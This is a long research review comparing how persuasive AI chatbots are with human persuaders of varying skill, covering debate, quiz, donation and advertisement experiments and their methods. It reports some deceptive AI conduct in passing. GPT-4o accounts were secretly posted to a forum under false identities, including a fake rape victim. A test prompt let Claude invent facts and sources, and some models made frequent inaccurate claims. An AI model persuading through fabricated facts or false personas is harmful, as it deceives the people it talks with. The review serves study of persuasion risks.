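Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. The models may have had the wrong information, or may have been unable to use it well. Months of private conversation might be far more useful than age and party allegiance, which might help little, for predicting which argument about water companies will convince someone. The experiments give good grounds to doubt claims that a few personal details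 make political AI far more persuasive, but they don't test a persuader who knows someone intimately.

### People the experiments leave out

Every result in this section comes from people who agreed to take part. Participants in the expert comparison were adults on Prolific who were fluent in English, and many came back for several conversations. AI's lead also held in people's first session, so it does not depend on those who returned. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

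Weighting the results cannot fully correct for differences between people who join a study and people who don't. If a study has too few older people, researchers can give each one more weight, but this assumes that older people who join online studies respond like those who don't. Suppose a tenth of adults would join a study, and a chatbot moves them by 10 points on average. The average effect across all adults would be 1 point if the chatbot had no effect on the rest, but nearly 12 points if it moved the rest by 12. Researchers can't tell from the study alone which is closer to the truth.

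Long studies select people even more strongly. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after checking data quality. Those who finished had sent 40 messages to an AI and filled in the same questionnaires four times. The sample also excluded anyone over 69, but it included 69 people who had never heard of language models such as ChatGPT, a group that studies of regular AI users would miss.

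The expert comparison included no children, and Talk2AI accepted only adults. Researchers have good reasons to be careful about persuading children in experiments. But results for adults are a poor guide to how a chatbot might influence a 12-year-old, because even the youngest adults in these samples have had years more practice at recognising when someone wants something from them.

People in a mental health crisis are missing from these studies for similar reasons. A responsible researcher would not assign someone with delusions to a chatbot that tries to change their beliefs, and someone in acute distress is unlikely to sign up for a paid survey. Yet the criminal case and several of the lawsuits described earlier involve people who were psychotic or had a serious mental illness. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable groups, mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future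 work. Until researchers find a safe way to study these groups, perhaps through records of past conversations, a small average effect among healthy adult volunteers should not reassure anyone about them.

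## Which humans the AI is compared with

People differ in how well they persuade, so whether AI persuades "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. Researchers call these people, or the messages they produce, the human baseline. Baselines so far range from short essays by survey workers to live conversations with world champion debaters.

### Written arguments and advertisements

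Early comparisons used text that people read without replying. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which covered 56 claims on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Three survey participants each wrote about 250 words in support of each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument.

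The human arguments had the highest average score, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small enough to be due to chance. The result is now dated, and the baseline was modest because the writers had no particular expertise in persuasion. Claude's score was also an average over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt let Claude invent facts and sources, so someone willing to use it would have got more persuasive arguments than the average suggests. Another problem, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, is that readers of the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once.

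People who choose to argue on a forum are a harder baseline to beat. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's replies around the 80th percentile of persuasive posts on ChangeMyView. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that researchers in Zurich later posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum without telling its users, and that these accounts reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. But the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Most human users presumably wrote as themselves, so the percentile reflects the use of false identities as well as skill in argument.

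A political campaign would want to know how a chatbot compares with its advertisements. Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 10,465 people. In the first, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower state college fees for illegal immigrants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The AI and the advertisements won over almost exactly the same share of people, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale.

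By August 2025 the result had changed. In the first experiment of their seven-model comparison, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. They also meant to show an advertisement about the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the page blank. They instead used the earlier study's estimate of 9.7 points, reduced to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is larger than either figure, but the adjustment nearly doubles the gap, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

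Better models may explain only part of the improvement since the earlier study, because the prompts changed too. The earlier chatbots had instructions to listen, show compassion and build rapport, much like the deep canvassing prompt that did worse than a bare instruction in the *Levers* study. Those chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, compared with 614 in August 2025.

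The chatbot's lead over an advertisement is also weak evidence of how it compares with human persuaders. The advertisement lasted a minute at most and could not answer objections, whereas the chatbot conversed for about seven turns. A volunteer typing in the chatbot's place might have beaten the advertisement too.

### Opponents and paid persuaders

To compare an AI's persuasiveness with a person's, researchers have to have a person take the AI's place in the same kind of conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, the opponent could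 see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics.

The human opponents received a flat fee of about $3.15 and earned nothing extra for changing anyone's mind. Even against this weak baseline, GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly outperform them. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 21.9% higher than in debates between humans, but the confidence interval was wide (16.2% lower to 77.3% higher). When GPT-4 had personal data, the odds were 81.2% higher (26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues report this as GPT-4 winning 64.4% of the contests that were not ties, which follows from the odds ratio (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644).

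The experiment can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07. The finding that GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than humans still stands.

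*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed the objection that the human persuaders had no reason to try. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

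Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. These figures make the two look closer than they were, because people would have chosen many of those answers anyway. Comparing quiz takers' accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone gives a better measure:

| Persuader | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
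|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human with a bonus | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy about one and a half times as much as the humans did when arguing for the truth, and lowered it nearly twice as much when arguing for a falsehood.

But Claude's lead over the humans shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice less often. Claude would therefore have won by much more if the quiz had only one question, and might not have won at all if it had 20.

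The results also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study (62.6% compared with 59.3% on the same kinds of question), although it was better at misleading people.

### Experienced debaters and a panel of raters

A bonus makes people try harder but doesn't make them more skilled. For *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 experienced debaters for 100 debates against Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. Five raters read each debate and picked a winner without knowing who had written which side.

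Llama won 51.2% of the time, which is too close to half to tell apart with this number of debates. Its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters, but the ranking is imprecise because each human took part in only about five debates. Raters gave the model higher marks for clarity, confidence and formality, but generally not for evidence, originality or how convincing it was.

Raters' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner. But they were watching the model try to beat an opponent. A model could be good at this and still be poor at changing the mind of the person it is talking to, or the reverse.

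### An average of seven studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The combined estimate, in Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples), was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

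The human baselines behind this average had little in common. They included lay opponents, people offered a bonus, real propaganda and campaign videos. The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used a video as its baseline, supplied nearly half of the participants. About 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, so the average combines comparisons in which AI was more persuasive than the human baseline with others in which it was less persuasive. It is therefore too simple to conclude from the average, as is often done, that AI was about as persuasive as a human in 2025.

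The models were also old. The literature search ended in May 2025, and 40% of the participants were in studies of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the topic nor the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the differences on its own. An analysis combining these factors suggested that AI did relatively better in conversations, but it estimated five effects from only 12 results, so the pattern could easily be noise. They did not test whether the skill of the human persuaders mattered.

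### Five groups of human persuaders

In their expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately varied the human persuaders' skill. Between October 2025 and May 2026, five groups of people argued for the same ten UK policies as the AI, in the same chat window, and the researchers measured everyone against the same control conversation. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all six used the information prompt.

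The first group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find more talented ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main study, and 87 took part. Some of them must have advanced partly by luck, but this does not inflate their result, because the main study measured them again in new conversations.

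The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters chose the ten policies by discussion and vote, so every persuader in the study had to argue for positions that suited the debaters. After coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for a second round. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

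The table gives each group's effect on opinion, in points on the 0–100 scale. "Prizes" means £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the four best persuaders in the group.

| Group | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
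| Canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours' paid research in total, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders earned more per conversation when their effect was larger relative to the AI's, so they had a direct reason to try to match it.

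The AI's effect was about 13 points, which made it nearly three times as persuasive as ordinary workers but only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. A study that used only ordinary workers for comparison, as most earlier research did, would have reported a lead almost twice as large as the one over debaters.

Surprisingly, the debaters beat the tournament winners by only about one point, which could be chance, even though they had an average of almost nine years of competitive experience. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, even though they earned nearly six times as much per hour. The canvassers' experience is in raising money, which is a different job from typing policy arguments to a stranger, so they are a weaker test of professional skill at changing opinions than one would expect from their 10,000 conversations.

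### Coaching the debaters

People sometimes improve by studying a machine that beats them, as board game players have done. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 43 returning debaters a tool that let them talk with the AI and read its instructions. The debaters could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions before arguing the same policies again.

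The debaters' style became more like the AI's. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead shrank by more than that, from 6.0 points to 4.1, presumably because the AI also performed slightly worse in the second study. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in their own study, while the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three studies.)

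The experiment had no group of debaters who came back without coaching, so practice rather than coaching could explain even the small gain. It also tested only eight hours of training, whereas chess players have studied computers for decades. A debater who trained against an AI for a year might improve much more. The coached debaters did match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, a result the next section examines.

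### A contest for donations

The fourth experiment was a fairer test for the canvassers because they were asking for donations to a charity they knew. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

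Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors who talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is evidence against the idea that people still have an advantage in warmth, at least in text.

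Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI stayed 14.7 pence ahead, it would be about eleven times as effective at the bottom of that range and a little over twice as effective at the top.

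Participants could also give no more than £1 of money they had just received, whereas the firm's real donors gave an average of about £36. Linch argues that the result may not carry over to ordinary donations for this reason. Every participant had already agreed to a conversation, so the experiment left out much of a canvasser's work, such as getting a stranger to stop and listen. It therefore shows that the AI was better at one part of fundraising.

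### Looking for one person who beats the AI

A group average could hide a few very persuasive individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. There were 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 returning debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

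This sounds decisive, but part of it follows from the method. A debater's simple average over about 18 conversations depends a great deal on luck, so the model pulls each person's result towards the average for their group. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The share of a person's apparent advantage that the model keeps is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

where τ is the standard deviation of true skill within the group, σ is the standard deviation of results from one conversation to the next, and *n* is the number of conversations. The researchers put τ at 0.7 points for the debaters. If σ is 15 points, an assumed but plausible figure, and *n* is 18, then *w* is about 0.04. A debater whose conversations went 10 points better than the group's average would be credited with an advantage of only 0.4 points. With so much shrinkage, almost nobody could have come out ahead of the AI.

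The analysis without shrinkage is therefore more informative. Only 3 of its 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, fewer than chance would produce if every human had equaled the AI. This rules out that many of the humans matched the AI, but it can't rule out that one or two did, because 18 conversations are too few to identify an exceptional person reliably.

The small spread matters more for estimating peak human skill. If debaters' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, even a one-in-a-million debater would be only about 3.3 points above the group's average. That would give an effect of between 11 and 12 points, still smaller than the AI's. On this view, individual talent makes too little difference to the task for any undiscovered debater to match the AI.

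The spread may be larger in some groups. The 0.7 is an average across all the groups, which the researchers used because their model could detect no variation among the debaters. For the tournament winners, they calculated that a new member would have a 0.09% chance of exceeding the AI's average, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. At that rate, about 900 of every million such people would exceed the AI's average.

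The tournament result also supports this. If ordinary workers' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a perfectly chosen top tenth would average about 1.2 points above the whole group. The winners were 2.5 points better than ordinary workers. Higher pay and practice may explain the rest of the gap, or the standard deviation among ordinary people may be larger than 0.7. All these calculations also assume that skill follows a bell curve, which is least certain for the very best performers.

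Even if the spread were truly small, the result would apply only to this task, in which everyone had about 14 minutes to type to a stranger about an assigned policy. A great speaker's skill might make little difference under those conditions.

### What "superhuman" would mean

Linch distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional, the best humans at each kind of persuasion, and superhuman persuasion. To count as superhuman, an AI must be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. Linch places current AI between the first two levels. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently modest influence on the world so far.

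Part of this disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Linch includes founding movements, building relationships and shaping what a whole society pays attention to. A text conversation about water companies or child poverty tests almost none of that. If "persuasion" means changing a stranger's stated opinion in one typed conversation, the AI was better than the professionals in these experiments and probably better than nearly all humans. Under Linch's broader definition, the experiments measure only a small part of the skill, and AI's low visible influence is a reasonable ground for doubting its ability. That evidence is weak, though, because even a capable system has little influence if few people use it to persuade.

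The size of the lead also matters. In chess, "superhuman" means the best human almost never wins. If results for both the AI and the debaters varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average lead of 4.6 points would mean the AI did better than an elite debater in about 59% of matched conversations. That is a large advantage over a million conversations, but someone watching a single pair would have trouble telling which persuader was stronger.

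Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that other groups, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might do better than those they tested. Each has skills that the experiment gave little chance to use. A salesperson can decide which customers are worth pursuing, change the offer and call again next week. A politician can promise something in return for support, and many of their listeners already identify with their party. The donation contest was the study's closest equivalent to a sale, but the canvassers could not choose whom to approach or adjust what they were asking for.

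Friends and doctors raise a different problem, because much of their influence comes from who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective, whereas everyone in their study was a stranger. A patient may readily accept advice from a trusted doctor that no stranger could persuade them to take. Excluding the effect of trust makes sense if the aim is to compare the quality of arguments. But someone who wants to know whether an AI could talk a patient out of a treatment needs to know whether it can overcome the doctor's influence, including the part that comes from trust.

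Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of friends, or patients and their doctors, and randomly assigning each person to discuss the same question with the person they know, a stranger or an AI. Comparing the friend or doctor with the stranger would show how much the relationship adds. Without such an experiment, the evidence applies only to comparisons between AI and human strangers, some of them very skilled, who meet a participant once and communicate by text.

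## Making the human and AI conditions comparable

Recruiting good human persuaders isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the AI also differs from them in how fast it writes, how many facts it can draw on and how the other person in the conversation sees it. Some of these differences are part of the AI's ability, while others exist only because of the experiment's rules. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a difference would remain if a real campaign used the same people and chatbot. The chatbot would still write faster than a volunteer, but the volunteer would be free to paste in prepared answers, which an experiment might forbid.

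### Speed and length

Throughput is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would take nearly nine minutes, and the whole conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

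The AI also wrote more than the humans in other studies. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, though the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the person they were persuading.

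To find out how much of the AI's lead depends on throughput, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write like a debater. The targets were 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Software controlled the delay, varying it at random around the target, but length was harder to control because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

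target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations that are complete. Suppose a model has finished 40% of its conversations and averaged 60 words instead of 51. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. In the end, the capped AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

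With the cap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The uncapped AI beat the capped one by 4.2 points. The coached debaters wrote 59 words in 110 seconds, so the match was close but not exact.

### Does the cap explain the ability or remove it?

When the cap makes both sides write the same amount at the same speed, the AI is no better than a well-prepared expert. One interpretation is that the AI's advantage comes from quantity and not from a deeper understanding of people. The other is that the cap removes a real ability, much as slowing a calculator to a clerk's pace would.

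Both readings are right, but for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict how a chatbot will affect opinions in a text chat should use the uncapped result, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down. The capped result is more useful for judging whether AI argues better word for word, and for predicting persuasion in settings that limit everyone, such as a debate with fixed speaking times.

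Even the capped AI had a persuasive effect of about 9.7 points, roughly twice that of ordinary workers, though the two were measured in different studies. It might have done better with a prompt designed for short replies, since the information prompt had proved effective in conversations without a word limit.

The cap changed length and delay together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Jones and colleagues partly answered this by slowing GPT-5's replies so that messages arrived about as often as those from human persuaders (every 30 seconds, compared with 32), while leaving them about four times as long. Persuadees chose the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI kept its lead even when slowed, which suggests that length or content matters more than speed. But these human persuaders were ordinary participants, much weaker opponents than the debaters.

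### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that throughput helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The cap reduced claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with versions of the AI, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjustment for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was close to zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

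Persuadees' ratings also fit this account. When the researchers capped the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much.

As in the *Levers* study, nobody randomised the number of claims, so the correlation across the 13 conditions doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Although there were thousands of conversations, only four of the 13 conditions are groups of humans, and with four points even an R² of 0.89 just misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The cap is better evidence of cause because participants were randomly assigned to the capped AI, but it changed length, delay and the number of claims at once.

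The coached debaters' claims rose by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The capped AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. For the AI, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the capped AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval for the actual difference. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, or the debaters did something else useful that a count of claims doesn't measure, such as choosing an argument that suited the listener.

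Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might cause more persuasion: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. To test whether the number of claims matters at all, researchers could have an AI make 5, 15 or 40 claims in replies of the same length, delivered at the same speed.

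### Inaccurate claims

In the expert comparison, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Counting only accurate claims predicted the effects less well (R² = 0.75).

Persuadees also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the persuadee's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

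These results come from policy debates, where a listener can rarely check a statistic during the conversation. Truth mattered more in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the questions had correct answers and people started out confident. On the final question, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Its smaller gap could be due to chance, but defending a false answer may be harder for people than for an AI.

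People also make things up. When Jones and colleagues assigned persuaders to argue for the correct answer, the humans still made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

Any comparison should therefore measure the accuracy of both the human and the AI messages, because an honest charity can't use an advantage that depends on inventing statistics. In the expert comparison, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so a single figure for "AI" would hide a difference that matters to anyone choosing a model.

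### Sounding certain

Liu and colleagues also suggest that AI has an advantage because it expresses more conviction. They counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", in the quiz conversations. Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did, and people complied more with persuaders who used them more.

In a statistical model with five features of the text, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. The number of words accounted for 4.8 points, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The quiz results therefore don't favour conviction over throughput as clearly as the significance tests suggest. The researchers also warn that they counted words without regard to context, and that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of the AI's style. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less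 persuasive overall.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data and found no support for it. Their AI used fewer maximizers than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Conviction may still matter in a quiz, where a person who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how sure the persuader sounds.

### What people believe about their partner

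Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Hiding this probably did not make the two conditions equal, because few people would believe that a human was writing 294 words a second. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, 94% of those who talked with the AI recognised it as one, even though the researchers had slowed it down. Those who talked with a human guessed no better than chance.

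The measured difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans may include the effect of people believing that their partner is an AI. Researchers can isolate this effect by keeping the text the same and changing only what they tell participants about its source.

Labeling a written message as AI-generated has only a small effect on how much it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label reduced this by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with an interval from a reduction of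 2.9 to an increase of 0.8. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. These results rule out a large penalty for the AI label but not one of 2 points, which would matter in a comparison where the AI leads by only 4 or 5.

The effect of knowing that something came from an AI varies across other studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. That makes sense, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, whereas a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote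 it.

People can argue back in a conversation, which they can't do with a labelled message. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions.

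Two similar experiments on false beliefs disagree with this result and with each other:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". The AI argued equally well under both descriptions. But only 45% of the expert group later wrote in a way that clearly showed they thought the expert was human, and 21% suspected an AI.
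- Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points when people thought they were talking to a human and by 7.9 when they knew it was an AI. People saw the supposed human as more neutral.

The result from Ballot and colleagues calls for some caution because they excluded 87 people who doubted that the "human" was real, and nobody in the AI group could fail that check. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they removed and those they kept, but they could not check suspicion itself.

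The topic may explain some of the disagreement. People may accept a machine's judgement on exercise but want a human's on their health. What they have heard about AI may matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, making a chatbot seem biased also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general.

The 5.9-point gap between labels in the COVID-19 experiment is larger than the AI's lead over elite debaters. If beliefs about the partner had as large an effect in the expert comparison, they could have hidden much of the AI's advantage or, if the effect ran in the direction Tomaino describes, produced much of it. These beliefs may also have affected how persuasive the capped AI was, as people rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the uncapped one. It might therefore have lost some of its persuasiveness because people argued back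 more, not because they heard fewer claims.

An experiment could separate the effect of the partner from the effect of what people believe about the partner by telling half of the people in each condition that their partner is an AI and half that it is a human. To estimate how persuasive a chatbot would be where the law requires disclosure, researchers should tell participants that they are talking to a chatbot.

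### Pasting and preparation

Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that no human could use AI-written text. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message during the conversation.

The ban on pasting ensured that the debaters wrote their own messages, but it also stopped them from reusing text they had prepared in advance. They did hours of paid research for the study and could have drafted a polished paragraph on every common objection, as people who answer messages for a living often do. The AI needed no such preparation, because it can write a detailed answer almost instantly. Its lead seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available, so the ban may have contributed to that lead more than any other rule. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have slowed the humans down.

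A better rule would let persuaders paste from notes they had written under supervision before the study. That would keep out AI-written text without forcing an expert to retype the same statistic 18 times. Nobody has tested how much this would help.

### Typing and talking

Text suits an AI unusually well. A human debater in the study wrote about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think, while people ordinarily speak at about 150. Speech would also slow the AI down, because listeners couldn't understand 294 words spoken in a second. If the AI's lead over experts comes mostly from producing words faster, that lead should be much smaller in a spoken conversation.

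This prediction could be wrong. An AI could still fit more facts into each spoken minute. Humans might also gain from tone of voice, eye contact and status, though the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite gives only modest grounds to expect this. In one study, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In another, adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

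The result therefore depends partly on the medium. Much campaigning and customer service now happens by text, so a typed contest is realistic for those uses. It is a poor guide to persuasion in person, such as in a courtroom, on a doorstep or at a family dinner.

### A tested prompt against free choice

The AI in the expert comparison used the information prompt, which had already been tested, while the humans chose their own approach, so the study seems to compare an optimised system with people who had to improvise.

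The prompt raised persuasion by 27% in the *Levers* study. If it had the same effect here, an AI with a plain instruction would have had an effect of about 10 points instead of 13, and its lead over elite debaters would have been about 2 points instead of 4.6. The newer models may well use facts without being told to, in which case the prompt added less.

Being free to choose how to persuade doesn't seem to have held the humans back much. In 71% of human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones. The coached debaters could also read the AI's instructions, so they knew what had worked for it.

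The more serious inequality is in feedback. Researchers had chosen the AI's prompt by measuring how much thousands of people changed their minds. The elite debaters had about five practice conversations before the first study but did not learn how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners learned only whether they had advanced. A human who saw a score after each of several hundred conversations might discover techniques that nobody thought to put in a prompt.

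Using the best available prompt is still reasonable, because a real campaign would. But the human persuaders should then have an equivalent chance to learn what works, or the comparison will partly measure how much research has gone into each side.

Having to defend a position they disagree with could also put humans at a disadvantage. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned each human persuader an answer to defend. Overall, persuaders did about equally well when arguing for the answer they had originally chosen (50%) and against it (48%), so disagreeing with the assigned position probably matters less than one might expect.

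### Per conversation, per hour or per pound

All the leads described so far are measured per conversation. That unit makes sense when the persuadee's attention is scarce, but other units can change the ranking.

The debaters were far more persuasive per word than the AI, achieving about two-thirds of its effect with less than a fifth of its words per reply. For someone limited to a short text message, this would matter more than the average effect of a 14-minute chat.

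An hourly comparison depends on whether it counts the persuader's time or the persuadee's. One human can hold about four 14-minute conversations an hour, while a company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so the AI's lead per hour of the persuader's time has no natural limit. Its lead per hour of the persuadee's time is about the same as its lead per conversation, if conversations with AI and humans last equally long.

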